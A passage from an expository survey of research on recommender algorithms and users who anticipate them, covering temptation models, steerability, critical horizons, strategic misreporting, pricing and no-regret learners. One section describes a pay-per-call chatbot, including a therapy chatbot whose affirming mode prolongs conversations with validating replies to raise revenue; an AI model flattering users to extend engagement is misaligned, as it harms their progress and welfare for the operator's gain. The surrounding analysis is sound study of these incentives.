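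Knowing which items are good for someone isn't enough either. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) moves the conflict from how long a user watches to what she picks. In its model, each item has an *enrichment*, which is what she truly gets from it, and a *temptation*, which is its immediate pull. She chooses the option with the highest weighted average of the two, and one of her options is something off the platform. One of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as his first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. He finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

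Suppose a user picks whichever option scores highest, with a weight of 0.4 on enrichment and 0.6 on temptation. A documentary with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 2 scores 4.8, while scrolling through another app, with an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 8, scores 5.2. If the platform recommends only the documentary, she goes to the other app and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends a sitcom with 6 of each, which scores 6, she watches it and gets an enrichment of 6. But if the platform adds a gossip clip with an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 9, she picks the clip, which scores 6.2. The platform therefore serves her best by showing the sitcom alone. Anwar and colleagues conclude that for a student avoiding exam revision, the platform may do best by recommending nothing.

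Good intentions do change how a platform responds to evidence that its inference is wrong. A company that wants happy users has a reason to look for such evidence, unlike one that wants only viewing time.

### What stopping and returning can reveal

A defender of learning from behaviour can reply that the platform has been learning from the wrong behaviour. In the model, only system 2 decides when to open or close the app, so a better learner could use when people stop and whether they come back, instead of total time.

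Stopping times alone are a poor guide to a user's utility. Two feeds might each have an average item worth 3 and an outside option worth 1. On the first, the span is 0.9 and the moreishness is 0.8, so on average the user wants 10 items, watches 14, and gets a utility of 16. On the second, the two probabilities are swapped, so on average she wants 5 items, watches 14, and gets a utility of 1. The entire distribution of session lengths is the same on both feeds, because each session is the sum of a wait set by the span and a wait set by the moreishness, less one item, and swapping the probabilities doesn't affect the distribution of that sum. A platform therefore couldn't tell the two feeds apart by session length, however many sessions it recorded.

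The learner can find out which feed is moreish by giving system 2 extra chances to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a suggested break as an item with low moreishness, low value and high span, and they prove that mixing types of content averages their parameters. If a break with no moreishness, no value and a span of 0.99 replaces one item in ten, sessions on the first feed barely change, falling from 14 items to 13.6, and the user's utility stays at about 16. On the second feed, sessions fall to 9.8 items and her utility rises from 1 to about 5. The drop in session length shows that the second feed is the moreish one. This inference requires an assumption about how a break affects the user, which behavioural data can't supply.

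The platform also has to be willing to accept the result. If it judges the experiment by session length, it will conclude that breaks are a bad idea, especially on the feed where they help most. Measuring engagement over a longer period may reduce this problem. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models users whose interest declines with extended use, so letting them rest can help even a learner that maximizes only long-run engagement.

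Whether people return is more informative, particularly when they differ in what else they could be doing. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example in which outside options are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the span is 0.5, and an item's value rises from 1 to 1.7 as moreishness goes from 0 to 1. Their formulas give these results.

| Moreishness | Items per session, among those who stay | Share of people still using the app | Items per person, counting those who left | Average utility per person |
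|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 100% | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 100% | 2.3 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 92% | 2.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 3.5 | 62% | 2.2 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 6.0 | 4% | 0.2 | 0.00 |

A platform that measures only the sessions of its remaining users sees steady improvement down the table while its audience disappears. One that counts everybody stops at a moreishness of about 0.4, where people get over 90 per cent of the best achievable utility. In this example the defender's reply works well, without surveys and with only a small change in what the platform counts. It works less well when nobody is close to leaving, because attendance shows only whether a person's utility is above zero. Everyone uses the app at a moreishness of 0 and at 0.25, so attendance is the same at both, although the second is a fifth better for them.

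Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, develop the reply furthest. They call the stay-or-quit decision in Kleinberg and colleagues' model unsatisfactory, since real users come more or less often depending on how satisfied they are. In their own model, every session raises the rate at which the user returns, through a moreishness effect that fades quickly and a utility effect that fades slowly. If the moreishness effect halved every day and the utility effect every month, then after a week less than 1 per cent of the first and about 85 per cent of the second would remain, so late returns would mostly be a sign of utility.

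Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a learner can separate the two effects using only what it showed people and when they came back. On synthetic data, recommendations based on the estimated utility served simulated users much better than maximising engagement did. The method assumes that impulses fade faster than satisfaction. If a habit keeps pulling someone back for months, the method will count it as utility, and the researchers say they don't model long-term addiction.

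Kleinberg and colleagues themselves expect return visits to reflect both systems. A friend's message with a video embedded in it, for instance, puts the user in front of the content before system 2 has had any say. The same goes for someone who has the app open before she has thought about it. The reply therefore works best for people who decide to visit, and their visits are the ones that system 2 was already policing. (If she can also refuse particular items, as in Shirali's model, she has a way to influence the feed without leaving it.)

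## The case that users need foresight to steer the algorithm

If the singer comes on while a listener is working, the listener can skip the song without closing the app. Shirali considers a service that maximises listening time and gives the listener's welfare no weight. What the listener can achieve there by skipping depends on how far ahead she looks and on who else is listening.

Everyone in this model is an anticipating user, so the only way to be short-sighted is to discount the future. As before, a user can refuse an item but can't control how long she stays with it.

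Suppose the music example also includes other listeners. Some of them, the workers, get 1 from calm music and 0.8 from the singer, while the rest, the fans, prefer the singer. Everyone who plays the singer stays for 10 minutes, and everyone who plays calm music stays for 5. Fans play whatever comes on. When a session starts, the algorithm has data on what share of listeners are workers and how each group habitually behaves, but not on which group this listener belongs to.

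### What a skip reveals

Each group commits to a habit, which is the probability of playing each kind of item. Shirali assumes that people always play their favourite kind, and that they skip the other kind only if they do so often enough to change what the algorithm chooses. For a worker, that means skipping the singer more than half the time. If she played the singer 60 per cent of the time, the service would get an average of 6 minutes per appearance, against 5 for calm music, so the algorithm would keep choosing the singer even if it had correctly identified her as a worker.

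Under these assumptions only a worker skips the singer, so after one skip the algorithm switches to calm music for the rest of the session. If the user plays the song, she is more likely to be a fan, and the case for continuing with the singer is stronger. Everybody plays calm music, so playing it reveals nothing about the user. The algorithm therefore has two plans to compare. It can open with the singer and switch at the first skip, or open with calm music and stay there.

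Suppose that workers always skip the singer. With a worker, opening with the singer loses the service 5 minutes, once. With a fan, it gains 5 minutes on every item. If the algorithm also discounts the future and has an effective horizon of 10 items, the gain from a fan is worth 50 minutes. The expected advantage of opening with the singer is therefore

$$50 \times P(\text{fan}) - 5 \times P(\text{worker})$$

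and the algorithm opens with the singer whenever this is zero or more. The rule is linear, meaning that it multiplies each probability by a fixed number and adds up the results. Shirali proves that the same kind of rule works for any number of groups, or *types*. The algorithm recommends the tempting item when

$$\sum_{\theta} h_\theta \lambda_\theta \ge 0$$

where $\lambda_\theta$ is the probability that the user is of type $\theta$, and $h_\theta$ is what the service gains or loses by starting that type on the tempting item. In the example $h$ is 50 for fans and −5 for workers. Each type's number depends on its own habits and viewing times and on the algorithm's discounting, but not on what other types do.

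The rule strongly favours the singer. With a horizon of 10, the algorithm opens with calm music only if workers outnumber fans by more than ten to one, which means they make up more than about 91 per cent of listeners. If it considered only the current item, a bare majority would be enough, and with a horizon of 100, the threshold would be 99 per cent. The algorithm's foresight puts workers at a disadvantage because testing the singer on one of them loses little, whereas a fan who listens to calm music never reveals that she would have stayed longer for something else.

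### The steerable set

A type's *steerable set* is the range of habits that lead the algorithm to open with the item that type prefers. Finding it requires adding up everyone else's contributions to the rule and checking whether this type can outweigh them.

Suppose 95 per cent of listeners are workers. The fans contribute 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 in favour of the singer. Workers who always skip the singer contribute 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 against, so the service opens with calm music. The workers could play the singer up to about 31 per cent of the time without changing this outcome, so their steerable set runs from 0 to about 0.31.

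If only 80 per cent of users are workers, the fans contribute 10 and the workers can contribute at most 4 in the opposite direction. No habit the workers adopt can outweigh the fans, so the steerable set is empty.

When the set isn't empty, a worker gets calm music from the first item, however heavily she discounts the future. She loses nothing by being ready to skip the singer, because the singer never comes on. When the set is empty, she has to give something up to be recognised.

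This is why people with rare tastes have the hardest time. Two women with identical interests can be treated very differently if most of the audience shares those interests in one case but not in the other. Other groups that skip the singer, such as parents putting children to bed, help a worker by moving the default towards calm music. But anyone who would be better off with calm music and plays the singer anyway affects the rule just as a fan does, so other people's short-sightedness makes it harder for the worker to get calm music.

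The types in this model don't coordinate with one another. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses groups of users who do, for instance by liking and commenting more on content they have agreed to promote. It proves that, under certain conditions, an engagement-maximising learner does at least as well with this coordination as with sincere responses, so a platform would have no obvious reason to resist it.

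### How far ahead she has to look

Suppose the steerable set is empty and the singer comes on. If the worker always plays the singer, she gets 0.8 now and 0.8 from every later item. If she skips, she gets nothing now and 1 from every later item. By skipping, she loses 0.8 at once and gains 0.2 per later item, so she is better off skipping only if she cares about more than four later items, which means her effective horizon, including the present item, must exceed 5.

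In general, let $r(a)$ be the tempting item's value to her, $r(b)$ the better item's value and $\gamma$ her discount factor. Always playing the tempting item is worth $r(a)/(1-\gamma)$, and skipping it is worth $\gamma\,r(b)/(1-\gamma)$. Skipping is better when $\gamma > r(a)/r(b)$, which in terms of her effective horizon is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r(b)}{r(b)-r(a)}$$

The right-hand side is her *critical horizon*. If the singer were worth 0.95 to her instead of 0.8, her critical horizon would be 1/0.05, or 20 items. The same threshold applies if her first item is random instead of chosen by the algorithm.

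Skipping only some of the time is never the best choice here. She learns nothing new from playing the singer and faces the same decision at the next item, so if skipping is worthwhile at all, it is worthwhile from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, always playing is worth 8 to her, playing half the time about 8.9, and always skipping 9. With a factor of 0.7, the order reverses, and the values are about 2.7, 2.4 and 2.3.

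To measure what short-sightedness costs, Shirali adds up the user's rewards without discounting and compares them with what a perfectly patient user of the same type would get. Over 1,000 items, the patient worker gets nothing from the first and 1 from each of the others, for a total of 999. A worker whose horizon is below 5 gets 800. Her regret is 199 and grows by 0.2 with every further item. A worker whose horizon is above 5 does exactly what the patient one does. She falls 1 short of someone who had calm music from the start, and the gap never widens. (This is a form of policy regret counted in welfare, though the alternative course of action is the user's rather than the learner's.)

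Shirali says the short-sighted worker has been aligned to the algorithm's objective, even though users commit first in this game. The worker knows that skipping the singer would get her calm music, but she still decides to listen.

The critical horizon is long only when the two items are nearly equal in value, so a user who falls short of a long one loses little per item. With the singer at 0.95, she has to look 20 items ahead, but she loses only 0.05 per item if she doesn't. By the formula, a user who gives in never loses more per item than the better item's value divided by her own effective horizon. Someone who looks 20 items ahead therefore loses at most a twentieth of that value. The losses can still add up over years of daily use, but this limit rules out some of the worst cases. A user also skips any item that has negative value to her, even with a horizon of 1. The content that traps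 people in this model is mildly worthwhile, unlike the endless unwanted clips in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where impulse can override the decision to leave.

Patience also doesn't help if the session is short. Over four items, she gets 3 if she skips the singer and 3.2 if she plays the singer. Because the algorithm starts from scratch each session, she has to skip the singer again tomorrow.

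### Adding a "not interested" button

Without a button, skipping a song identifies the user as a worker but also deprives her of a song she would have half enjoyed. Shirali considers what happens if the user can identify herself without skipping, by making a small effort that the algorithm observes, such as an extra click.

Suppose the click lowers her utility by 0.1. She can still listen after clicking, but not every time. The click reveals her type, but calm music is more profitable for the service only if she plays the singer less than half the time, so that the singer earns fewer minutes than calm music would. If she looks far enough ahead, her best plan is to click whenever the singer comes on and listen just under half of those times.

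The first item is then worth about 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.3 to her on average, instead of nothing. Compared with always playing the singer, she gives up 0.5 now and gains 0.2 on each later item. She needs 2.5 later items to make up the loss, so the critical horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. Shirali's general formula gives the same answer:

$$\frac{r(b)-\big(\rho\,r(a)-c\big)}{r(b)-r(a)} = \frac{1-(0.5\times0.8-0.1)}{1-0.8} = \frac{0.7}{0.2} = 3.5$$

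Here $c$ is the cost of the click and $\rho$ is the time she spends on the better item divided by the time she spends on the tempting one, which is 5/10 in the example. (One of the paper's corollaries has the short-sighted users limiting their listening instead of the far-sighted ones. This appears to be a slip, since the main theorem and its proof have it the other way round.)

| Value of the singer | Loss per item if she gives in | Critical horizon, no button | Click costs 0.1 | Click is free |
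|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 20 | 12.5 | 10.5 |

Even if clicking the button cost nothing, she would need some foresight, because she would still have to turn down the singer more than half the time on the first item. In many signalling problems a cost keeps people honest, but the cost of the click doesn't help her here, because a fan has no reason to click on a song she likes and get calm music instead.

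The button helps least with the most tempting content. If the singer held her for 50 minutes instead of 10, she could listen on only about one occasion in ten. That would be worth 0.08 to her, too little to justify the click, so she would do better to skip, and the critical horizon would go back to 5.

Shirali also says that clicking can enlarge the steerable set of a user whom the default works against, but the formula in the same theorem implies the opposite. When 95 per cent of listeners are workers, they can play the singer up to 31 per cent of the time and still get calm music by default. If they always click, the limit falls to about 24 per cent, because the algorithm gives up less by trying the singer on a listener who identifies herself at the first song. The button therefore reduces the sacrifice for people who have to make one to steer, but it doesn't make the sacrifice any easier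 to avoid.

Some platforms already have a button for marking a post "not interested." *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people give feedback to recommenders, found that this was the most common kind of explicit feedback. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok, found that explicit feedback usually reduced unwanted content more than implicit feedback did, though not in every run.

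### How the burden grows when refusals are ambiguous

The critical horizon of 5 depends on a single skip being conclusive, which requires the algorithm to have learned each type's habits. That is plausible for common types but less so for rare ones, because the platform has less data on their habits. Users of rare types are also the most likely to need to steer.

Real listeners also skip songs for unrelated reasons, such as a ringing phone. Suppose that 1 per cent of listeners are workers, who always skip the singer, and that everyone else skips the singer one time in ten. By Bayes' rule, one skip raises the probability that a listener is a worker from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, a second raises it to 50 per cent, and a third to 91 per cent. If the algorithm switches only after the third skip, a worker has to go without music three times before getting what she wants. Skipping is then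 worthwhile if $\gamma^3 > 0.8$, which requires a horizon of about 14 items instead of 5.

If one listener in 10,000 is a worker, it takes five skips to reach the same probability, and the horizon is about 23. In Shirali's own model, rarity affects whether a user has to give something up to steer the algorithm, but not how much, because only people who want the other item ever refuse this one. Once people also skip by accident, rarer users have to give up more.

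Having only two kinds of item also shortens the horizon the user needs, because when she turns down the singer, calm music is the only alternative. On a service with hundreds of kinds of content, turning one down gives the learner little information about what she would like instead. If the learner tried three tempting kinds in turn, each worth 0.8 to her, before reaching calm music, she would again need a horizon of about 14.

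In Shirali's model, users know what every item is worth to them but depend on the algorithm to find the items. But a worker who has rarely heard the calm music may underestimate it. If she thinks it is worth 0.9 instead of 1, she will skip the singer only if she looks more than nine items ahead. People who have had the tempting feed for years may be the least likely to know what they would gain from a different one.

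Weak willpower is less of a problem in the model. A worker who means to skip the singer every time but gives in 40 per cent of the time still gets calm music eventually, because each lapse only delays the first skip. But her plan fails if she gives in more than half the time. This limit depends on how tempting the item is, so if the singer held her for 50 minutes, she would have to skip more than nine times in ten.

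The model simplifies by having the algorithm respond only to whether she played an item, not to how long she stayed. In practice, listening times might identify a worker even if she skipped nothing, but this wouldn't necessarily help her. If the service learned that she was a worker who stays 10 minutes with the singer and 5 with calm music, it would still earn more by playing the singer.

Shirali also leaves out the people who make the content, who may respond to what the algorithm recommends. If most listeners play the singer, musicians have a reason to make more songs like the singer's and fewer calm ones. Even if a worker had steered her feed successfully, it could then have less good music to offer her, and her own skips would be too few to change what musicians produce.

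### A chatbot with several modes

Shirali applies the model to a chatbot that charges for each call and can operate in different modes. In an educational mode, long conversations suit a student who wants to learn, so she and the company want the same thing, as in the fan's case. An engineer who needs a quick answer would prefer a short exchange, which puts her in the worker's position.

The paper's other example is a therapy chatbot with an affirming mode, which prolongs conversations with emotionally validating responses even if this delays real progress. Over weeks of therapy, the algorithm chooses which mode to start each conversation in, and the client can refuse to talk in the affirming mode.

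The burden can vary greatly between users. If the mode that earns the company less is worth 1 to each of these users and the other is worth 0.8, as in the music example, both have a critical horizon of 5 conversations. For the engineer, refusing means closing the chat without an answer, and five questions might take her an afternoon. For a client who talks to the chatbot once a week, refusing means a week without help, which she will accept only if she cares enough about her progress more than a month from now. If the affirming mode is worth 0.95 to her rather than 0.8, she has to look 20 weeks ahead. She also has to know that the other mode would do her more good, which is hard to judge before trying it.

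Unlike a listener, she can tell the chatbot what she wants. In the model, such a request is a signal that takes almost no effort to send and would identify her immediately. But if she asked for less reassurance and then talked for twice as long whenever the chatbot reassured her, an algorithm that maximised conversation length would keep reassuring her. Her request would change its behaviour only if she were also willing to end the conversation more than half the times it reassured her. A company that charged a flat fee would have less reason to prolong conversations, so her request alone might be enough.

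## The case that anticipation distorts what the algorithm learns

When the worker in the music example skips the singer, she gets her calm music, but the service's records now show her as unwilling to listen to a singer she is a fan of. The records are accurate about what she does under this algorithm, but wrong about what she likes and possibly about what she would do if the algorithm changed.

Cen and colleagues argue that this problem is general. Most learning systems treat users' responses as sincere, and the optimistic argument requires them to be. But users who anticipate what the algorithm will do are partly responding to the algorithm itself.

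### Hiding a taste for comedy

Cen and colleagues illustrate the problem using a film platform that gains 1 whenever a user clicks on a film. The user gains 1 if she likes the film and loses 1 if she dislikes it. The platform sorts its films into horror and comedy, and it can describe a user only as someone who clicks on horror alone, comedy alone, or anything. It usually recommends films in proportion to how likely she is to click on them under its current description, but occasionally it picks one at random.

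As an illustration, suppose there are ten horror films and ten comedies, and one recommendation in ten is random. A user likes eight of the horror films and four of the comedies. If she is myopic, she clicks on whatever she likes, eventually including a comedy. The "only horror" description assigns zero probability to a click on a comedy, so one such click rules it out. The platform then treats her as someone who clicks on anything and shows her an even mix of the two, and she likes 60 per cent of what it shows her.

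If she anticipates this, she never clicks on a comedy. The platform settles on "only horror", 95 per cent of her recommendations are horror films, and she clicks on 76 per cent of what she sees. In every 100 recommendations she passes up about two comedies that she would have enjoyed, a small loss compared with the improvement in her feed. Cen and colleagues prove that, if random recommendations are rare enough, any user who likes films in both categories, but a larger share of one than of the other, has a reason to hide some of her tastes.

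The platform gains too, since its click rate rises from 60 to 76 per cent. A platform that keeps its algorithm fixed never does worse with an anticipating user than with a myopic one if its payoff is the same as hers. This also holds if their payoffs differ only as they do in this example, where the platform profits even from clicks she would regret. Cen and colleagues describe such behaviour as a form of coordination, in which the user makes up for the platform's crude categories. With other payoffs, though, the platform can lose. The music service loses five minutes of listening per item when the worker steers it towards calm music.

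### What happens when the platform changes its algorithm

The platform's data are still misleading, even though both sides are better off. Suppose the platform plans to filter out violent and crude films, which would remove seven of the eight horror films she likes and all six comedies she dislikes. Its records show that she clicks on eight in ten horror films and no comedies, so it predicts that the filter will lower her click rate from 76 to 75 per cent.

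In fact, she would now do better to pass for a comedy fan, because she likes all four remaining comedies but only one of the three remaining horror films. If the learner started over with the filter in place, she would click only on comedies and her click rate would reach 96 per cent. The platform would have rejected a filter that was good for both of them, because its records contain no clicks on the comedies she has been avoiding.

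Cen and colleagues show that such errors can be about as large as the platform's payoff allows, even if the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one and the platform has a very detailed set of user descriptions. This is because a tiny change in the algorithm can make a user switch from one way of presenting herself to another. They show that a damaging combination of algorithm and user exists, but not how common such combinations are. But if users are myopic, a sufficiently detailed set of descriptions makes the prediction as accurate as the platform likes.

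A platform could test the filter on some of its users instead of predicting its effect, but the trial would have to last long enough for them to notice the change and drop their old habits. In the first week, the horror fan would probably keep skipping comedies, so the filter would seem to have failed.

Better descriptions of users can also hurt the platform. An anticipating user behaves so that the platform misclassifies her in a way that benefits her. Suppose engineers add a fourth description, the fan of gory films, which fits her record better than "only horror" but leads to a feed she likes less. To avoid that feed, she may also have to skip some of the horror she enjoys, and the platform loses those clicks. Cen and colleagues prove that this can happen under broad conditions, although adding descriptions would do no harm if her behaviour stayed the same.

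The platform also cannot easily find a signal that users won't adjust. If people become selective about what they "like", it can instead measure how long they pause over each post, but they can change how they scroll once they learn of this.

How much this matters depends on how many people change their behaviour to influence the algorithm. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that most users will pick the option they like best at the moment, and that better ways of telling a recommender what they want would give them less reason to manipulate it. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes users who distort their behaviour to help the algorithm learn their preferences, and cites published tutorials on how to "train" a feed.

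### When users can afford to be sincere

Cen and colleagues' remedy is to design algorithms that users don't need to outwit. They define an algorithm as *κ-trustworthy* for a user, where κ is a number, if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, she can't do better than by responding to each item as a myopic user would.
- If she responds that way, her long-run average payoff is at least κ.

The second condition is necessary because an algorithm can meet the first by being useless. If a service recommended only videos that everyone hates, the best response would be to ignore them all. That is also the sincere response, so nobody would have a reason to pretend.

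The film service fails the first condition. If it kept a separate estimate for each film, the user could click on all twelve films she likes and, apart from the random recommendations, would see only those. Her payoff would be 0.96 per recommendation, and she could not improve on it by pretending. The platform's click rate would also be 96 per cent, so in this case it has good reason to earn her trust. But adding only a few descriptions might not be enough, since the new set has to include one that fits her sincere behaviour.

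Poor categories are one of three reasons Cen and colleagues give for users to hold back. Another is that people want different things at different times, and the platform can't tell which mood they are in. Someone who watches both junk and serious videos may keep two accounts so that neither habit affects the recommendations for the other. The third is that an algorithm may overreact, for example by filling a feed with a topic after one click.

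They recommend offering several algorithms, such as a personalised feed and a chronological one, and letting people send feedback. A user who can pick a feed to match her mood doesn't have to disguise that mood. Both measures give users more reason to be sincere, instead of penalising pretence as many anti-manipulation schemes do.

A platform won't always want to do this. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that it may gain so much from users' adapted behaviour, or depend so little on its data for other purposes, that trust isn't worth the effort. The music service is an even harder case, because it would have to give up listening time it could otherwise keep to let the worker respond sincerely and still get calm music.

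### Exaggerating what sets you apart

Haupt and colleagues remove this conflict by studying a platform that has exactly the same goal as its users. It shows each new user random items during a trial period, then chooses one kind of content to recommend from then on. A user gains 1 from each item she plays and likes, loses 1 from each she plays and dislikes, and gets nothing from those she skips. The platform assumes that her choices in the trial simply reflect her tastes, but she knows how it will use them to decide what to recommend.

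Their main example has a majority and a minority whose tastes overlap. Suppose the majority likes country music, the minority likes jazz, and both like chart hits. The period after the trial counts twice as much as the trial. The trial is so short that a person who plays every jazz track she is offered gets through only a third of a track on average, and many people finish with no plays recorded.

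If 45 per cent of users are jazz fans and they skip the hits, a blank record is more likely to come from a jazz fan, so the platform responds to it with jazz. A jazz fan who likes everything in both categories then has a reason to keep skipping hits. Playing them would gain her 0.33 on average during the trial, but it would also give her a 20 per cent chance of finishing with a hit on her record and no jazz, which the platform treats as a sign of a country fan. She would lose 2 from that mistake, so the expected loss is 0.41.

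If only 10 per cent of users are jazz fans, the platform responds to a blank record with country, and skipping hits no longer helps a jazz fan. She needs some jazz on her record. Suppose she likes only 80 per cent of jazz tracks. She still plays the other 20 per cent, because doing so lowers her payoff by 0.067 during the trial but raises her chance of being recognised by about five percentage points, which is worth 0.079.

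(In the paper, the minority does both at once. This appears to be a slip, because under the rule the paper gives the platform, a user who avoids mainstream content gets minority content even with a blank record, so consuming more of it achieves nothing.)

In both cases, the minority looks more stereotypical than it is. Haupt and colleagues prove that when there are two types of user, this exaggeration harms other members of the same group. If other jazz fans never play hits, a jazz fan who does looks like a country fan. Each jazz fan would be at least as well off if the rest behaved sincerely, but none can bring that about alone. But in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, users distort their ratings to help one another, and nobody in that model ends up worse off.

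The exaggeration can cancel most of the benefit of learning. In the case with 45 per cent jazz fans, a jazz fan who skips hits gets 2.33 in total. If the platform had ignored its data and recommended hits to everyone, she would have played them freely during the trial and got 2.67. The platform can't easily discover this, because its records show jazz fans who never play hits. Haupt and colleagues prove that a platform that allowed for the exaggeration would do at least as well overall as one that treated the data as accurate. But the platform would need to know how tastes are really distributed, which it can't learn from distorted data.

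They propose three remedies that require less knowledge:

- The platform can assume that minorities are somewhat larger than they appear in its data.
- It can promise not to base recommendations on content that everyone likes, as if it switched on an incognito mode automatically.
- It can fill the trial with items that people are likely to enjoy but that still distinguish one group from another.

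They also favour buttons for liking content or asking for less of it, because these let a user enjoy a song without that counting as a request for more. People can distort these signals too. One TikTok user told them about "liking" animal videos without enjoying them, to get away from darker content. The platform would be mistaken to treat those likes as evidence of enjoyment, though they accurately showed what the user wanted to be shown.

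### Lying to your own agent

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2022) shows that a person can benefit from lying to a learning program that works solely for her when other people have such programs too. The main example is online advertising, where companies tell an automated agent what an advertisement is worth to them and let it bid. Each agent is a no-regret learner that maximises the payoff its owner has described.

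In their simplest example, two agents play a game repeatedly, and the first owner's true payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival plays left | Rival plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Her agent plays top | 1 | 3 |
| Her agent plays bottom | 2 | 4 |

Bottom is better than top by 1 whatever the rival does, so an honestly informed agent learns to play bottom. The rival's agent does best by playing left against bottom and right against top. Facing bottom, it learns to play left, and she gets 2.

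Suppose she tells her agent that top-left is worth 5 instead of 1. Her agent now plays top half the time, which leads the rival's agent to play right three-quarters of the time. Her true average payoff rises to 3. Larger lies raise it towards 3.5, because the rival's agent then plays right almost always. Her agent makes the wrong move for her half the time, but she gains more from the change in the rival's behaviour than she loses from those moves.

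Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this incentive exists whenever one player has a move that is best for her whatever the other players do, but would do better by publicly committing to a different strategy. The result requires that her agent accept a wide enough range of false reports.

If both owners lie, they can end up better or worse off than if both had been honest. In the example above, the second owner can respond with a lie of her own, and both still do better. But in a market where two firms choose how much to produce, both do worse. With honest reports, each firm earns 1/36. If one understates its costs, its agent produces more, the other agent cuts back, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32. When both understate their costs, they overproduce and earn 1/50 each. Their customers benefit because the price falls by a tenth.

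The gain comes from the way other learners respond, not from a fault in the agents, each of which has no regret on the payoffs it was given. A person alone with her feed has no rival agent to influence, so her reasons for pretending must come from something else, such as crude categories or a conflict with the platform.

### A buyer who refuses a good price

In repeated pricing, the interests of the buyer and seller openly conflict. A seller offers the same buyer one item per round at a price between 0 and 1. The buyer accepts or refuses, and the seller uses that decision to set later prices. In 2013, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed were among the first to study this problem with buyers who look ahead.

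Suppose the item is always worth 0.80 to her. If she is myopic, she buys whenever the price is lower than that, and the seller can find her value by repeatedly halving the range. She buys at 0.50 and again at 0.75, refuses at 0.875, and so on. After ten rounds the seller knows her value to within about 0.001, and from then on it charges almost exactly 0.80. Over 1,000 rounds, she gains less than 1 from purchases worth about 800 to her. The seller has very little regret, because it earns almost as much as if it had known her value from the start.

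Now suppose she refuses every price above 0.25. The same search leads the seller to conclude that the item is worth only 0.25 to her, and it charges that for the remaining 990 rounds. She gains 0.55 on each purchase, or about 545 in total. She has to turn down some good offers first, including one at 0.50 in the first round, but the lower price more than makes up for them. Even with an effective horizon of only 10 rounds, her discounted gain is 2.4 if she holds out and 0.36 if she doesn't.

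The buyer's refusals corrupt the data from the seller's point of view, but for her they are the only thing that stops the seller from taking everything. In this case, a learner that gets sincere responses serves her worse.

### Playing against a learner with no regret

The buyer can exploit the seller because she knows how it will react. Two papers from 2026 examine how much this knowledge helps against no-regret learners in general. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) considers *zero-sum* games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. In a penalty kick, for example, the kicker picks a side, the goalkeeper dives, and one of them succeeds.

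If the goalkeeper is a no-regret learner, he leans towards the side that would have stopped the most goals so far. A kicker who knows his rule can kick left, which makes him lean slightly left, and then kick right. Each pair of kicks gives her slightly more than her fair share of goals, and the more strongly he reacts, the more she gains. But in a zero-sum game, her total extra gain can't exceed his regret. If he chooses his reaction speed well, his regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of kicks, so over 10,000 kicks she gains at most about 100 extra goals, ignoring constants, or 0.01 per kick.

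Reacting more slowly doesn't necessarily protect the learner. In other zero-sum games, some of the learner's moves are plainly bad, and a slow learner takes longer to drop them. Until it does, the opponent gains by playing a fixed safe strategy. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that the learner minimises its total loss by balancing the danger of reacting too quickly against that of reacting too slowly, which again gives the square root.

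*Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026), a second paper by the same researchers, examines whether random errors in the learner's information would protect it, especially if it also reacts less and less over time. Under the paper's conditions, an opponent who sticks to one strategy can gain only a limited total amount, however long the game lasts, but one who exploits the learner's movements can still gain at roughly the square-root rate.

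Users and platforms rarely play zero-sum games. When their interests partly overlap, the learner's regret no longer limits what the other side can gain, and its advantage can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The patient buyer's extra 0.55 per round is an example.

Anticipation can also harm the person the learner works for. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis cite earlier results on auctions in which a seller who understands a no-regret buyer's algorithm extracts nearly all the surplus. A shopper who uses such an agent could therefore end up with almost none of it, as the myopic buyer does, even though her agent has no regret.

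### Learning late

An anticipating user distorts her behaviour because the learner will soon act on it. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, propose weakening that incentive by making the learner wait. If it uses each response only after $D$ rounds, then what she does now can't affect anything sooner than that. Suppose her payoff in any round lies between 0 and 1 and her discount factor is $\gamma$. The most she can gain from a distortion is then the discounted value of every round from $D$ onwards:

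$$\gamma^{D} + \gamma^{D+1} + \gamma^{D+2} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^{D}}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a delay of 50 rounds, a user won't give up more than about 0.05 in any round to mislead the learner, so her responses are sincere except when she is nearly indifferent. The learner then only needs to tolerate small errors, which is much easier than dealing with a user who may do anything.

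The delay has to be much longer for patient users, as these maximum gains show.

| Rounds before the learner uses a response | Effective horizon of 10 | Effective horizon of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 99 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 90 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 61 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 37 |
| 760 | practically 0 | 0.05 |

No finite delay is enough for the users in Cen and colleagues' model, who don't discount the future.

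Waiting also makes the learner less efficient, because it keeps acting on old information. The simplest way to build in a delay of $D$ rounds is to run $D$ copies of the algorithm in turn, so that each gets its feedback before its next turn. This can multiply the regret by as much as $D$. If an algorithm's regret over 10,000 rounds is normally 100, a delay of 50 rounds could raise it to 5,000.

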